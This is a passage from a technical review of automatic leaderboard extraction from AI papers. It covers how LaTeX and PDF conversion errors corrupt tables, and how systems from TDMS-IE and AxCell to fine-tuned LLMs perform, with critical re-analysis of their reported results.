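Errors in captions and cross-references are harder to notice. Pandoc attaches captions in the `table` and `longtable` environments but not in `table*`, which two-column papers use for page-wide tables, so it keeps the cells of a `table*` and loses the caption. Pandoc also replaces references such as `\ref{tab:main}` with a number, but it counts only tables that have a label and sit in an environment it recognises. If the first table in a paper is a `table*`, the second table in the PDF becomes number 1 in the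 converted text, and a system that looks for the sentence discussing a table may read about a different one. Equation references have a similar problem. In September 2024, Pandoc's issue tracker had an open report that references worked for figures but not for equations in HTML output.

### A small results table with a merged header and a macro

The following table combines several of these features. It contains the BART and UniLM scores given earlier and shows the two best SQuAD 2.0 results in bold using `\best`, a custom macro defined in a style file.

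```
\begin{table*}
\caption{Question answering results.}
\begin{tabular}{lccc}
\toprule
      & SQuAD 1.1 & \multicolumn{2}{c}{SQuAD 2.0} \\
Model & F1        & EM          & F1              \\
\midrule
UniLM & --        & 80.5        & 83.4            \\
BART  & 94.6      & \best{86.1} & \best{89.2}     \\
\bottomrule
\end{tabular}
\end{table*}
```

BART's row contains three records: F1 of 94.6 on SQuAD 1.1, exact match of 86.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and F1 of 89.2 on SQuAD 2.0. The task appears only in the caption. Suppose that a pipeline converts this source to Markdown with a recent version of Pandoc and that the style file is missing. By the rules in Pandoc's code, the extractor would receive roughly this, with no caption:

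| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | |
| Model | F1 | EM | F1 |
| UniLM | – | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| BART | 94.6 | | |

Pandoc drops BART's two SQuAD 2.0 results because `\best` is now an unknown command, and Pandoc ignores it together with the number inside. Authors use such macros mainly to highlight their best scores, so this error removes the numbers that a leaderboard needs. The only F1 left for SQuAD 2.0 is UniLM's 83.4, which an extractor could mistakenly record as the paper's own result.

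Pandoc also leaves the table's header empty. It recognises at most one header row, and only when a horizontal line directly follows it. Here the line comes after the second row, so Pandoc treats both heading rows as data. A person or a language model can probably still make sense of the table, but a program that looks up metrics in the header will not find any.

Other converters can make a worse mistake with the merged heading by dropping the empty cell at the start of the top row. Every heading then moves one column to the left, and 94.6 ends up under SQuAD 2.0. The table below lists how each fault affects the record.

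| Fault | What the extractor sees | Field affected |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of `table*` lost | Nothing near the table names question answering | Task |
| Merged heading padded with an empty cell | No dataset above the last column | Dataset |
| Headings moved one column to the left | 94.6 under SQuAD 2.0 | Dataset |
| Header rows treated as data | "F1" and "EM" among the results | Metric |
| Macro `\best` undefined | Empty cells instead of 86.1 and 89.2 | Score |

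### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces no output. Pandoc stops with an error when it cannot parse a document or when two files include each other in a loop, and the pipeline can then set that paper aside for a person or another converter. Other tools that read arXiv source also fail this way. For *Layout-Aware Text Editing for Efficient Transformation of Academic PDFs to Markdown*, Duan (2025) prepared training data from arXiv papers of July and August 2023 with a program that matches source code to page layout. The program could not process some of the sources, so Duan continued with the 14,320 papers it could process.

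All five faults in the table above are silent, meaning that the converter produces a plausible document with something missing or misplaced. Lost text means a missing record, while a number under the wrong heading also adds a false one. For example, an F1 of 94.6 wrongly placed under SQuAD 2.0 would put BART ahead of RoBERTa.

Pandoc's log helps with some silent failures. It has messages for skipped content, files that Pandoc could not load, and characters such as ampersands in unexpected places. Pandoc sorts its messages into errors, warnings and information. The log cannot report a padded heading, because Pandoc does not treat the padding as a problem.

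### LaTeXML and arXiv's HTML

LaTeXML is an older converter that produces XML or HTML. It follows TeX's own processing, including macro expansion, much more closely than Pandoc does. arXiv uses it to make the HTML versions it offers for many recent papers. An extraction pipeline can download these pages and skip the conversion. HTML can also represent merged table cells directly.

Researchers tend to treat LaTeXML's output as correct. Duan used it to put different authors' formulas and tables into a uniform style, because LaTeX lets users define their own macros. Soric, Gracianne and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents*, used it to produce reference tables for 36,869 arXiv pages. They then scored programs that read PDFs by comparing their output with these tables. The test therefore cannot reveal LaTeXML's own errors, and a program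 that read a table correctly where LaTeXML did not would lose marks.

### GROBID, and a comparison of LaTeX with PDF

For papers without LaTeX source, the older extraction systems relied on GROBID, a machine-learning library that splits a scientific PDF into title, abstract, sections, references, figures and tables, and writes them as XML. Soric and colleagues note that HAL, the French national preprint server, uses GROBID in production. GROBID is small and runs without a graphics processor.

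Kabongo and colleagues compared text extracted from LaTeX and from PDF, using 4,209 papers available in both formats. They converted the LaTeX with Pandoc and the PDFs with GROBID, both to the same kind of XML. A single script then selected the title, the abstract, the start of the experimental section and the table text. They trained and tested four language models on each version of the text to predict whether a paper reported each known combination of task, dataset and metric.

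| Model | F1 from PDF | F1 from LaTeX | Recall from PDF | Recall from LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 94.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| BERT | 94.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 |
| BigBird | 94.0 | 90.7 | 92.4 | 87.2 |
| SciBERT | 93.2 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 88.6 |

All four models did better with the PDF text, which surprised the team because LaTeX should give cleaner text. Recall was 2.5 to 5.2 points lower with LaTeX, while precision changed by at most 1.1 points.

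Kabongo and colleagues suspect that the LaTeX passages were harder to learn from because they were longer, averaging 685 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 513 from PDF. Testing this would need a much larger dataset, and they left it to later work. Lost captions and tables would also lower recall without affecting precision much. The longer average is evidence against a widespread loss of tables, but a minority of papers could still have lost theirs. The per-field results do not help, because the paper prints identical figures for tasks, datasets and metrics under both routes even though the overall figures differ. This looks like a copying error.

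The experiment also left out scores. A model can recognise that a paper reports F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from words anywhere in the text, even if the table's columns are scrambled. This explains how GROBID could do so well here and still come last in a test of table extraction.

### Twenty-one PDF parsers on 451 arXiv tables

Horn and Keuper ran that test on LaTeX tables from arXiv papers of December 2025, chosen to be too new for most parsers' training data. They placed the tables with filler text on 100 artificial pages in varied fonts and layouts, so they had the exact source of all 451 tables. Twenty-one programs converted the pages, and Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, compared each result with the original and scored it from 0 to 10. A high score required correct values that a reader could match to the right row and column headings.

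| Parser | Type | All tables | Simple tables | Complex tables | Cost or time for 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 9.55 | 9.58 | 9.49 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 9.50 | 9.53 | 9.61 | $0.57 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised model | 9.08 | 9.41 | 8.91 | 30 minutes, one graphics card |
| Mistral OCR 3 | Commercial service | 8.89 | 8.92 | 9.07 | $0.20 |
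| Mathpix | Commercial service | 8.53 | 9.32 | 7.77 | $0.35–0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 7.14 | 8.03 | 6.48 | $1.00 |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Rule-based | 5.25 | 6.78 | 3.91 | 30 seconds, no graphics card |
| GROBID | Document parser | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.09 | 2 minutes, no graphics card |

GROBID's output had no table structure. Complex tables, which have several levels of merged cells, lowered some parsers' scores by more than two points and barely affected others. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate, parsing a day's 100 new papers in Computation and Language, at twelve pages each, would cost about seven dollars, so price is not a serious obstacle.

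A language model can judge table conversions reasonably well. Three people rated 518 pairs of original and converted tables, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their average, compared with 0.70 for the best rule-based measure. Rule-based measures count differing characters and misplaced cells, so they lower the score for harmless changes such as "85%" for "85.0%", but barely lower it for a lost decimal point that turns 1.12 into 112 or a plus sign that becomes a minus.

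Some doubts remain about this comparison. The judge and the two winning parsers belong to the same model family, and Mistral OCR 3 scored slightly higher than both on one rule-based measure. The human raters saw hints about possible differences, though these came from Claude Opus 4.6 rather than Gemini. The test pages also have about four and a half tables each, whereas the arXiv sample that Soric and colleagues collected has about one table for every six pages (6,308 tables on 36,869 pages). A parser has to find tables before it can read them. Soric and colleagues warn that errors in finding tables carry over into the reading of their structure, and that tests in which every page has a table overstate precision.

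Parsers with similar average scores can also fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 7.02, often omitted tables entirely but converted most of the others almost perfectly. GPT-5 mini had a similar average, but most of its tables had partial errors. Horn and Keuper remark that a missing table may be preferable to a corrupted one. For a leaderboard it is, because a pipeline can detect a missing table but cannot easily detect that two columns have been swapped.

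Even the best parsers are not reliable enough to use without checks. The strongest parsed more than 70% of tables perfectly, but Horn and Keuper still found altered values and headings attached to the wrong cells in the output of the Gemini 3 models. If 70% of tables are perfect and errors are independent, all four tables in a typical paper will be perfect only about 24% of the time. Many of the flaws will not affect a number that anyone wants to extract, so the share of papers with a wrong record should be much lower than 76%.

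Wang and colleagues tested 21 models, with some overlap, on the harder task of turning whole pages back into LaTeX. They measured table accuracy by how many of the original numbers appeared in the output. GPT-5.3 scored 91.1 out of 100, and their own much smaller model scored 89.2. A table with all its numbers in the wrong columns would get full marks, so the scores reflect lost or altered digits more than errors in table structure.

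### Giving the model the table's source code

The last option is to leave the tables unconverted. A program finds each table environment in the LaTeX source and passes its code to a language model, which works out from commands such as `\multicolumn{2}{c}{SQuAD 2.0}` which columns a heading covers. Ritzert's graph-learning leaderboard works this way. In a check of six language models on one table with 26 rows, every number they extracted was correct, but they disagreed about which rows to include, and three of them skipped nine rows.

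One table is weak evidence, but it agrees with Ritzert's broader observation that current models no longer make copying errors of this kind. Raw LaTeX also avoids most of the faults in the worked example. A model can guess that the macro in `\best{89.2}` only changes the formatting, but it could not guess what a heading such as `\sq` means, so the pipeline should send the macro definitions along with the table. The pipeline also has to merge the included files first, as Wang and colleagues did, and delete comments, which are the text after a percent sign that LaTeX ignores. Authors often leave old results in comments, and a model might mistake them for current ones. Pandoc removes comments automatically.

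### What conversion errors cost

Nobody seems to have measured how much conversion errors affect the extraction of complete records. Horn and Keuper scored tables but did not run an extractor on them. Kabongo and colleagues ran an extractor on two versions of the same papers, but they did not extract scores, and neither version was known to be correct. A proper measurement would run one extractor on the same papers in five forms (Pandoc output, LaTeXML output, parsed PDFs, raw table code and hand-corrected text) and compare the records. It could start with the 43 papers in SciLead and MetaLead, which already have careful reference records.

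An easier test is possible for the CLEF corpus, where 41% of the reference scores in the training data do not appear word for word in the papers. Searching the original LaTeX for these scores would show which ones conversion lost (those in the source but not in the converted text) and which ones volunteers probably rewrote (those in neither). Without this test, the low scores in the competition could come from the extractors, the labels or Pandoc, and the share due to each is unknown.

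### Checks that catch conversion errors

Several checks need no model. The pipeline can treat Pandoc's messages about missing files and skipped content as failures, since they often indicate a lost table. It can compare the number of tables in the source and the output. It can also flag texts of implausible length. The results, experiments and conclusion sections that *Effective Context Selection in LLM-based Leaderboard Generation* took from Pandoc's output averaged 1,586 words, but the shortest had 27 words and the longest 127,689, more than twenty times the length of an average full paper in the same corpus. Some extremes may be genuine, but a 27-word text is worth checking.

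Comparing numbers catches more errors. Before extraction, a program can check that each number in the source table also appears in the converted one. In the worked example, 86.1 and 89.2 would be missing, and the paper would go to a person or to a different converter. After extraction, the program can search the source for every extracted score, which catches invented numbers and lost decimal points. The search should allow for rescaled scores, such as 0.892 changed to 89.2, to avoid false alarms. Comments have to be removed from the source first, or an extracted score could match an outdated result in one of them.

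A number under the wrong heading passes both searches because 94.6 is in the source. To catch this error, the program must find the cell in the LaTeX code, count the columns to its left, including merged ones, and compare the headings above it with the dataset and metric in the record. For tables too irregular for this, the pipeline can extract the records twice, once from the LaTeX and once from the PDF, and send any disagreement to a person. Because the two routes use different software, they are unlikely to move the same number to the same wrong column.

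## Early extractors: fixed lists of names and table cells

From 2019 to about 2023, researchers built extractors from fairly small language models, each trained for one step of the work. Most of these systems could return only tasks, datasets and metrics from a list prepared in advance. Prompted language models now do most of the work, but some steps from the older systems are still used, such as cutting a paper down to the relevant passages.

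### TDMS-IE: testing a paper against a list

Hou and colleagues, then at IBM Research in Ireland, built TDMS-IE and the NLP-TDMS dataset. TDMS-IE takes a paper in PDF and a list of 77 combinations of task, dataset and metric. One model identifies which combinations the paper reports, and another finds a score for each.

Both models are versions of BERT, which can process only 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than a paper contains. Hou and colleagues therefore shortened each paper to a text they called DocTAET, after its four parts: title, abstract, experimental setup and table information. Simple rules select the last two parts. A sentence counts as experimental setup if it contains a cue such as "experiment on", "evaluated" or "corpus" and its section title mentions experiments, evaluation or datasets. Table information consists of captions and column headings, without the numbers. If the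 text is too long, the program keeps only the first 150 tokens of the experimental setup and the first 150 of the table information.

All four parts mattered. Micro F1 for finding the right combinations was 21.9 with only the title and abstract. Adding the experimental setup raised it to 32.2, and adding table information instead raised it to 50.8. Using all four parts gave 67.8.

To decide which combinations a paper reports, Hou and colleagues used textual entailment, also called natural language inference, a standard NLP problem in which a program judges whether a text supports a statement. DocTAET is the text, and each combination on the list is a statement. For the BART paper, the model should accept "question answering, SQuAD 2.0, F1" and reject "dependency parsing, Penn Treebank, UAS". A training paper that reports two of the 77 combinations supplies two examples to accept and 75 to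 reject.

The entailment model processes the words of each of the 77 combinations, whereas an ordinary classifier would treat the combinations as arbitrary labels. The entailment model can therefore learn that "Rg-2" in a table means ROUGE-2, and in principle it can be applied to a combination that never occurred in training. On test papers with at least one listed combination, TDMS-IE had a micro F1 of 66.0, against 33.6 for an ordinary classifier and 10.6 for plain string matching. In a separate test, on 108 papers whose combinations were all absent from the training data, it scored 54.9.

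The system considers only bold numbers as scores, because authors usually print their best results in bold. For each one, it collects the caption and column headings, and a second BERT model estimates how well this context fits a given dataset and metric. This step leaves out the task, since captions and headings rarely mention it. For each accepted combination, the system returns the bold number with the best-fitting context. In the small table used earlier to illustrate conversion errors, 86.1 and 89.2 are both bold, but only 89.2 has "F1" above it, so the system should pair 89.2 with F1 on SQuAD 2.0.

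With scores included, micro F1 fell from 66.0 to 11.8. The bold-type rule explains part of the drop, because only 18 of 23 reference scores in a sample of ten papers were in bold, and some authors also use bold for an earlier method that beat theirs. Hou and colleagues mainly blamed their PDF table reader. On 50 tables, it matched numbers to their captions and bold type with an F1 of 74.0, which fell to 43.0 when the row and column headings also had to be right.

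A larger trial gave similar results. Hou and colleagues ran the system on 3,855 conference papers from 2010 to 2015 and manually checked the ten top-ranked papers for each of ten leaderboards. On average, 46% of these papers belonged on the leaderboard and 86% dealt with the right task. Only five of the extracted scores were correct.

### AxCell: labelling the cells of a table

Kardas and colleagues avoided PDF tables by starting from LaTeX, which was available for about 90% of the machine-learning papers they collected. The first two of the four steps in their system, AxCell, use ULMFiT, an older type of language model that the team trained on arXiv papers.

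AxCell first classifies each table as a leaderboard (comparing the paper's method with others), an ablation (comparing variants of that method) or irrelevant. The classifier labels 29% of leaderboards as ablations and 26% of ablations as leaderboards, so AxCell extracts results from both and discards the weaker ones at the end.

The second step labels each non-numeric cell as a dataset, a metric, a model from this paper, a model from another paper, or something else. A cell that contains only "NMT-1" is hard to label from the table alone, so AxCell searches the paper for sentences that mention the same text. It masks the name in these sentences so that the classifier learns from the surrounding words instead of memorising famous names. The classifier also uses the cell's position and formatting. In tests on subjects absent from the training data, F1 ranged from 77.1 for speech recognition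 to 92.9 for semantic segmentation (labelling the regions of an image). In speech recognition, AxCell labelled 24% of papers' own models as models from other papers, which matters because it later discards results from other papers.

The third step links each number to one of the leaderboards on a list. AxCell gathers evidence, meaning words that may refer to a task, dataset or metric, from the number's row and column, the caption, passages that mention the table, the abstract and the whole paper. It then computes a probability for each leaderboard k with Bayes' rule, treating the pieces of evidence e as independent:

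P(k | evidence) = [P(k) × product of P(e | k)] / [the same expression summed over all leaderboards]

Each P(e | k) allows for the possibility that the word is there by accident. Leaving out factors that are the same for every leaderboard:

P(e | k) = noise × P(word by chance) + (1 − noise) × P(word | name in k)

The last term is zero if the word does not fit the leaderboard's name, and it shrinks when many names share the word. Kardas and colleagues set the noise values by hand. For datasets, noise is 0.01 in the table, 0.25 in the caption and 0.99 in the paper as a whole, and the chance of a stray word is 0.001. Suppose a word fits exactly one dataset and its probability given that dataset is 1. If the word is in the number's row or column, P(e | k) is 0.99001 for leaderboards with that dataset and 0.00001 for the others, a ratio of about 99,000 to 1. If the word appears only elsewhere in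 the paper's text, the ratio is about 11 to 1. The word "SQuAD" fits SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 equally well, so only the version number can distinguish them.

In its last step, AxCell drops results that belong to other papers' models and those with a linking probability below 0.8. For each leaderboard, it keeps the best remaining number, the highest for accuracy or the lowest for an error rate, and returns it only if its probability is at least 0.85. If the best number falls between the two thresholds, AxCell returns no score for that leaderboard, which avoids recording a weaker result as the paper's best.

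On the NLP-TDMS papers with LaTeX source, AxCell had a micro F1 of 25.8 for complete records, against 7.5 for TDMS-IE. For the names alone, the two systems were close, at 61.9 and 59.2, so nearly all the improvement came from the scores. AxCell had an advantage because TDMS-IE worked from PDFs, but also a disadvantage because Kardas and colleagues had not trained AxCell on that list of leaderboards. On their own larger test set, with 3,445 possible leaderboards, AxCell reached 28.7.

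Kardas and colleagues also traced where AxCell lost the reference records in semantic segmentation papers:

| Reason for the loss | Share of reference records |
|---|---|
| Table classified as irrelevant | 7.8% |
| Model missing | 3.2% |
| Wrong task, dataset or metric | 43.4% |
| Probability too low | 10.4% |
| Wrong record chosen instead | 6.5% |
| Correct at the end | 28.6% |

AxCell's most common dataset error was confusing the validation and test portions of the same dataset. It also had trouble distinguishing between several versions of intersection over union, a metric that measures how well a predicted region overlaps the true one.

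Results this weak were too unreliable for an automatic leaderboard, but they could still help a human annotator. At Papers with Code, the annotator selected cells in a table, and AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the number to the site's format. In a test that supplied the correct table types and cell labels, its first suggestion was right for 56% of records in both speech recognition and semantic segmentation. The right leaderboard was among the first five suggestions for 76% of speech recognition records and 93% of semantic segmentation records. Hand-written lists of alternative names raised these figures to 85% and 97%, but the lists covered only those two subjects.

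### ORKG-Leaderboards: over 90%, but without scores

A group in Hannover extended the entailment method for the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), an online library that stores research findings as structured data. In *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2021) kept DocTAET and the yes-or-no question but trained on 3,753 papers instead of 170. Pairing each paper with all of the roughly 1,800 combinations on the list would have made almost every training example a rejection, so they used a fixed number of randomly chosen wrong combinations per paper. Their system, ORKG-TDM, scored 73.9 on the NLP-TDMS papers, compared with 67.8 for TDMS-IE, and 93.0 on the new collection.

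Kabongo and colleagues then tried longer inputs in ORKG-Leaderboards, the 2023 system whose PDF and LaTeX versions were compared in the previous section. They gave XLNet and BigBird up to 2,000 tokens, against 512 for BERT. XLNet did best, with a micro F1 of 93.0 from LaTeX and 94.8 from PDF, but BERT was only 0.1 points behind, so the longer input helped very little.

These figures and AxCell's 25.8 measure different things. ORKG-Leaderboards does not extract scores, because preliminary experiments convinced the team that table data from PDFs was too noisy. For the BART paper, it would output "question answering, SQuAD 2.0, F1" without the score of 89.2. It also picks from a closed list, and every combination in its test papers also occurs in its training papers. The table below separates results for names from results for complete records. For TDMS-IE on all test papers and for the two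 ORKG systems, the figures leave out papers with no listed combination.

| System | Input | Test papers | F1, names only | F1, complete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDMS-IE | PDF | NLP-TDMS | 66.0 | 11.8 |
| TDMS-IE | PDF | NLP-TDMS, LaTeX available | 59.2 | 7.5 |
| AxCell | LaTeX | NLP-TDMS, LaTeX available | 61.9 | 25.8 |
| AxCell | LaTeX | Papers with Code | 56.1 | 28.7 |
| ORKG-TDM | PDF | NLP-TDMS | 71.1 | Not extracted |
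| ORKG-Leaderboards | PDF | Papers with Code | 93.9 | Not extracted |

The closest to a fair comparison is 71.1 against 61.9, although the test papers differ and ORKG-TDM was trained on the list in question. The increase from 71.1 to 93.9 came with a much larger training set and different test papers, not a new method.

The models seem to have learned something simpler than entailment. On the large collection, ORKG-TDM scored 91.3 from the title and abstract alone, compared with 93.5 from the full DocTAET input. Abstracts often omit the metric, so the model had probably learned which combinations of task, dataset and metric usually go with which subjects.

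Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2023), in *Zero-shot Entailment of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, ran the trained models unchanged on 1,000 newer papers whose task, dataset and metric combinations all included at least one unfamiliar element. Micro F1 fell from above 90 to 21.0 for BERT and 17.2 for XLNet. They concluded that the models had learned to classify papers into known categories and had not learned entailment.

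That conclusion is broadly right, but they describe the failure too harshly when they write that the models accepted most of the combinations offered and performed below chance. BERT's precision was 12.3 and its recall 77.3, so about one in eight of the combinations it accepted was correct. Random guessing from a list of many hundreds would do far worse. The models probably identified the subject of a new paper but accepted too many of the combinations related to it. Even so, about seven out of eight new leaderboard entries would be wrong.

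### TELIN: no LaTeX and no list

Yang, Wigington and Tensmeyer (2022) designed *TELIN* to work without AxCell's two main requirements, LaTeX source and a list of leaderboards. TELIN finds tables in a PDF with an image-recognition model and splits them into cells. A separate model, trained on 500 annotated abstracts, marks the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in the running text. This model does poorly on the short fragments in table cells, so TELIN compares each cell with the names it found in the text and copies the label of the closest match.

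TELIN then spreads labels by majority vote. If three of the five cells in a header row are datasets, it labels the other two as datasets. A name identified in one paper also helps TELIN label the same name in others. People review the tables with uncertain labels that, once corrected, would settle many others. TELIN retrains its name-finding model on the corrections and repeats the process.

On the Papers with Code test set, TELIN had a micro F1 of 26.3 for complete records, close to AxCell's 28.7. Yang and colleagues stress that people labelled only 75 tables for TELIN, against 1,400 for AxCell. The difference may be even larger, because the 1,400 comes from AxCell's first preprint and the published version gives 1,994. However, TELIN's reviewers seem to have labelled tables from the test papers, which AxCell's annotators did not do.

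Other details make the result hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues describe a test set of 731 papers, whereas AxCell's 28.7 comes from 516. Their abstract lists the four extracted fields as task, model, dataset and metric, but the body of the paper lists score instead of model. Timmer and colleagues found this ambiguous and asked them to clarify. The published F1 for names is 56.5, but the precision and recall beside it give 54.4. TELIN is best taken as evidence that a system can work without LaTeX or a list, but it is uncertain whether it matches AxCell.

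### Missing names and unreliable scores

Even a very large list leaves out many names. In *S2abEL*, Lou, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) corrected 15% of the cell labels in the tables that Kardas and colleagues had labelled, and linked dataset and method names to entries in Papers with Code. Of 8,429 cells, 42.8% referred to something the site did not list. This figure includes model names, which a result record does not need, so the share of missing datasets may be different.

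Even when the list had the correct entry for a cell, Lou and colleagues' system found it only a third of the time. Many errors involved generic words, such as "ours" for the paper's own method or "val" for a validation set. Human annotators also disagreed fairly often on the linking step, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.61.

AxCell handled new leaderboards better than the ORKG models because a curator could add a name to its list without retraining, though someone still had to notice the new name. Systems that looked for names without a list had not solved the problem either. One such line of work, which extracted methods along with tasks, datasets and metrics, had an F1 below 25, according to Kabongo and colleagues.

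Scores were no more reliable. AxCell's precision for complete records was 37.4% on its own test set, so more than 60% of the records it extracted didn't match the reference, partly because the volunteers' entries had gaps. Kardas and colleagues point out that a system can often infer the right names from other results in the paper, but to extract a score it must find the right table, row and column, and then the right unit. In the ORKG, Kabongo and colleagues expected authors to add their own scores to the combinations that the software had found.

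## Fine-tuned models and the choice of text to show them

An entailment system can only accept or reject combinations on its list, so it cannot record results on datasets too new to be listed. In *Instruction Finetuning for Leaderboard Generation from Empirical AI Research*, Kabongo and D'Souza (2024), from the Hannover group behind ORKG-Leaderboards, dropped the list and trained a language model to read part of a paper and write out the records directly.

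### From choosing to writing

The model's reply takes one of two forms. If the paper has results, the reply is a list in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each value with a label. For the BART paper, a correct list would include an entry like this:

```
{"Task": "Question answering", "Dataset": "SQuAD 2.0", "Metric": "F1", "Score": "89.2"}
```

If the paper reports no results, the reply is the single word "unanswerable". About a third of the training papers (4,401 of 12,388) carry that label, so training also covers papers with nothing to extract.

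A generative model can return names that are not on a predefined list, and it produces the score in the same step, whereas TDMS-IE needed a second model for scores. However, it can also invent a dataset or return a number that appears nowhere in the paper. TDMS-IE could pick the wrong combination of task, dataset and metric, but it could not invent a dataset. Timmer and colleagues note in their position paper that older methods often checked records against the text during extraction, while a language model's output needs a separate check.

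### Fifteen instructions for one question

Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each contain a written request, so that it learns to follow requests rather than only continue a text. Google had already trained FLAN-T5 this way on a collection of 62 language datasets. Kabongo and D'Souza trained a 780-million-parameter version further on record extraction alone.

The 15 instruction templates came from the same collection, eight from SQuAD 2.0 and seven from DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting or arithmetic. Each template has one slot for the paper's text and another for the question, which was always the same: what are the task, dataset, metric and score for the model that this article introduces? The templates differ only in the words around the slots, such as "Answer based on context" or a request to reply "unanswerable" if the question has no answer.

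Putting every paper into every template gives 12,388 × 15 = 185,820 training examples. Kabongo and D'Souza worried that the model would memorise papers repeated 15 times, so they kept a random half, 92,910 examples.

The wording of the templates mattered very little. On the papers with unseen combinations, the overall exact-match F1 was 17 or 18 for all 15 templates. A model trained without templates reached 8 or 9, which Kabongo and D'Souza take as evidence that instructions help. But the training set without templates presumably had one example per paper, about an eighth as many as the set with templates, so some of the gain may come from more training.

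They also write that their model beat earlier entailment systems by nearly 10 points of F1. The comparison is not valid, because AxCell's 25.8 is for complete records, while the new figure averages the F1 of the four fields. The new model almost never found the score (F1 between 0.1 and 0.2), so it would have produced almost no complete records.

Kabongo and D'Souza found that the input was the cause. FLAN-T5 had the same 512-token limit as BERT, so they gave it the shortened DocTAET text, which usually lacks the scores. Training therefore usually required the model to output scores that were missing from its input, which taught it to make them up.

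### Larger models on one graphics card

*Effective Context Selection in LLM-based Leaderboard Generation* repeated the experiment with two larger open models, Meta's Llama-2 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Each has about seven billion parameters. Training all of those parameters would need expensive hardware, so Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer used QLoRA (quantised low-rank adaptation).

The method leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to it. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, with d rows and k columns, the adapted version is

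W′ = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, W has 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 16, B and A together have about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. "Quantised" means that the method stores W in low precision, typically 4 bits per number instead of 16, which shrinks a seven-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Training took 20 hours on a single NVIDIA 3090, a card sold for gaming.

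Both of the group's papers on these models expand QLoRA as "Quantum-enhanced Learning Optimization for Robust AI" and say it uses ideas from quantum computing, but QLoRA is unrelated to that field.

### Three versions of each paper

The larger models could take longer inputs, so the team compared three versions of each paper. For the two shorter versions, a script extracted parts of the LaTeX source, and Pandoc then converted them to plain text.

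- DocTAET contains the title, abstract, experimental setup and table information, and averages 493 words.
- DocREC contains the sections on results, experiments and conclusions, which the script finds by their headings, and averages 1,586 words.
- DocFULL is the whole paper and averages 5,948 words.

The next table gives Mistral's exact-match F1 on the 1,401 test papers of the CLEF competition's first phase, where the combinations also occur in the training data.

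| Field | DocTAET | DocREC | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 33.38 | 26.77 | 0.81 |
| Dataset | 18.51 | 15.68 | 0.57 |
| Metric | 24.23 | 18.70 | 0.57 |
| Score | 1.87 | 6.36 | 0.56 |
| Overall | 19.50 | 16.88 | 0.63 |

DocTAET is best for task, dataset and metric names and for the overall average, and it became team L3S's main entry in the competition. DocREC more than triples the F1 for scores because it includes the results tables and the sentences that discuss them. This gain is more useful for a leaderboard, which cannot rank papers without scores.

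Even so, 6.36 is very low. Faulty labels cannot be the main reason, because about 55% of the reference scores in these test papers appear word for word in the text, and Mistral found only 4.9% of all the reference scores.

It is less clear why DocREC does worse on names. Its definition excludes the title and abstract, which usually mention the task, although the one example the team prints includes both. Some DocREC texts may also have been too long for the model, a problem that was certainly worse for full papers.

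Generation scores drop less than entailment scores on new leaderboards. In the competition's second phase, which used combinations absent from the training data, Mistral's overall F1 with DocTAET fell only from 19.50 to 16.14. The entailment models had dropped from above 90 to about 20 in a similar test. That test was harder, though, because every combination in it had at least one unfamiliar element, while the CLEF combinations could be new pairings of familiar names.

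Mistral did no better than FLAN-T5, which has about a ninth as many parameters and had an overall F1 of 18 on the same second-phase papers with the same kind of input.

### Distraction or truncation

With full papers, Mistral's overall F1 fell to 0.63 and Llama-2's to 1.03. The team concluded that long, unselective text distracts a model from its task, and D'Souza and colleagues repeated this as a main finding of the competition. Timmer and colleagues cite it in their position paper as a reason to keep shortening papers. Distraction probably didn't cause these drops, though it is a real effect in language models.

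The appendix lists a context length of 2,400, which developers normally count in tokens. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, the average full paper has about 7,700 tokens, more than three times the limit. If the software enforced the limit, it must have discarded most of the average paper, and such software usually cuts from the end.

The end of the input is the worst place to cut, because all 15 templates put the question after the paper's text. Removing the last two thirds of the input would remove the question and most of the results, leaving the model with only the introduction and a review of earlier work. The harm could be greater in training. Llama-2 and Mistral are trained on the input and the correct answer as one continuous text, so if the limit applied to the whole text, the answer would be removed too, and the training data would contain no example of a record.

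The published scores fit this account better than the idea that full papers distract the model. A distracted model should return many wrong records, such as baseline results or numbers from earlier work, and its precision should fall. With full papers, Mistral's precision was 30.76, higher than with DocTAET (23.06) or DocREC (23.78), and its recall was 0.32.

For datasets, Mistral's precision was 32.43%, which equals 12/37, and its recall was 0.29%, which is 12 out of roughly 4,100. It therefore seems to have returned about 37 records for the 753 papers with results, compared with about 3,000 when it read DocTAET. It did not often reply "unanswerable", because always giving that reply would earn a ROUGE-1 of about 46 on these papers, and Mistral scored 6.73. Most of its replies must have been neither records nor "unanswerable", as one would expect from a model that never saw the question.

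This is an inference, because the team does not say what happened to text beyond the limit. Rerunning Mistral with the question before the paper and a limit that fits the whole text would show whether it is correct.

The same limit may have affected DocREC. Its inputs average 1,586 words, or about 2,100 tokens, which is close to the 2,400-token limit, so a fair number of them were probably too long as well. If so, the comparison between DocTAET and DocREC also partly measures how much text was left after truncation.

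Other results from the same competition are evidence against the idea that extra text distracts models. Staudinger and colleagues, the Vienna team, prompted models without fine-tuning them. D'Souza and colleagues report that these models did significantly better with the full text than with selected sections, but the overview still concludes that full text hinders language models.

### The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o

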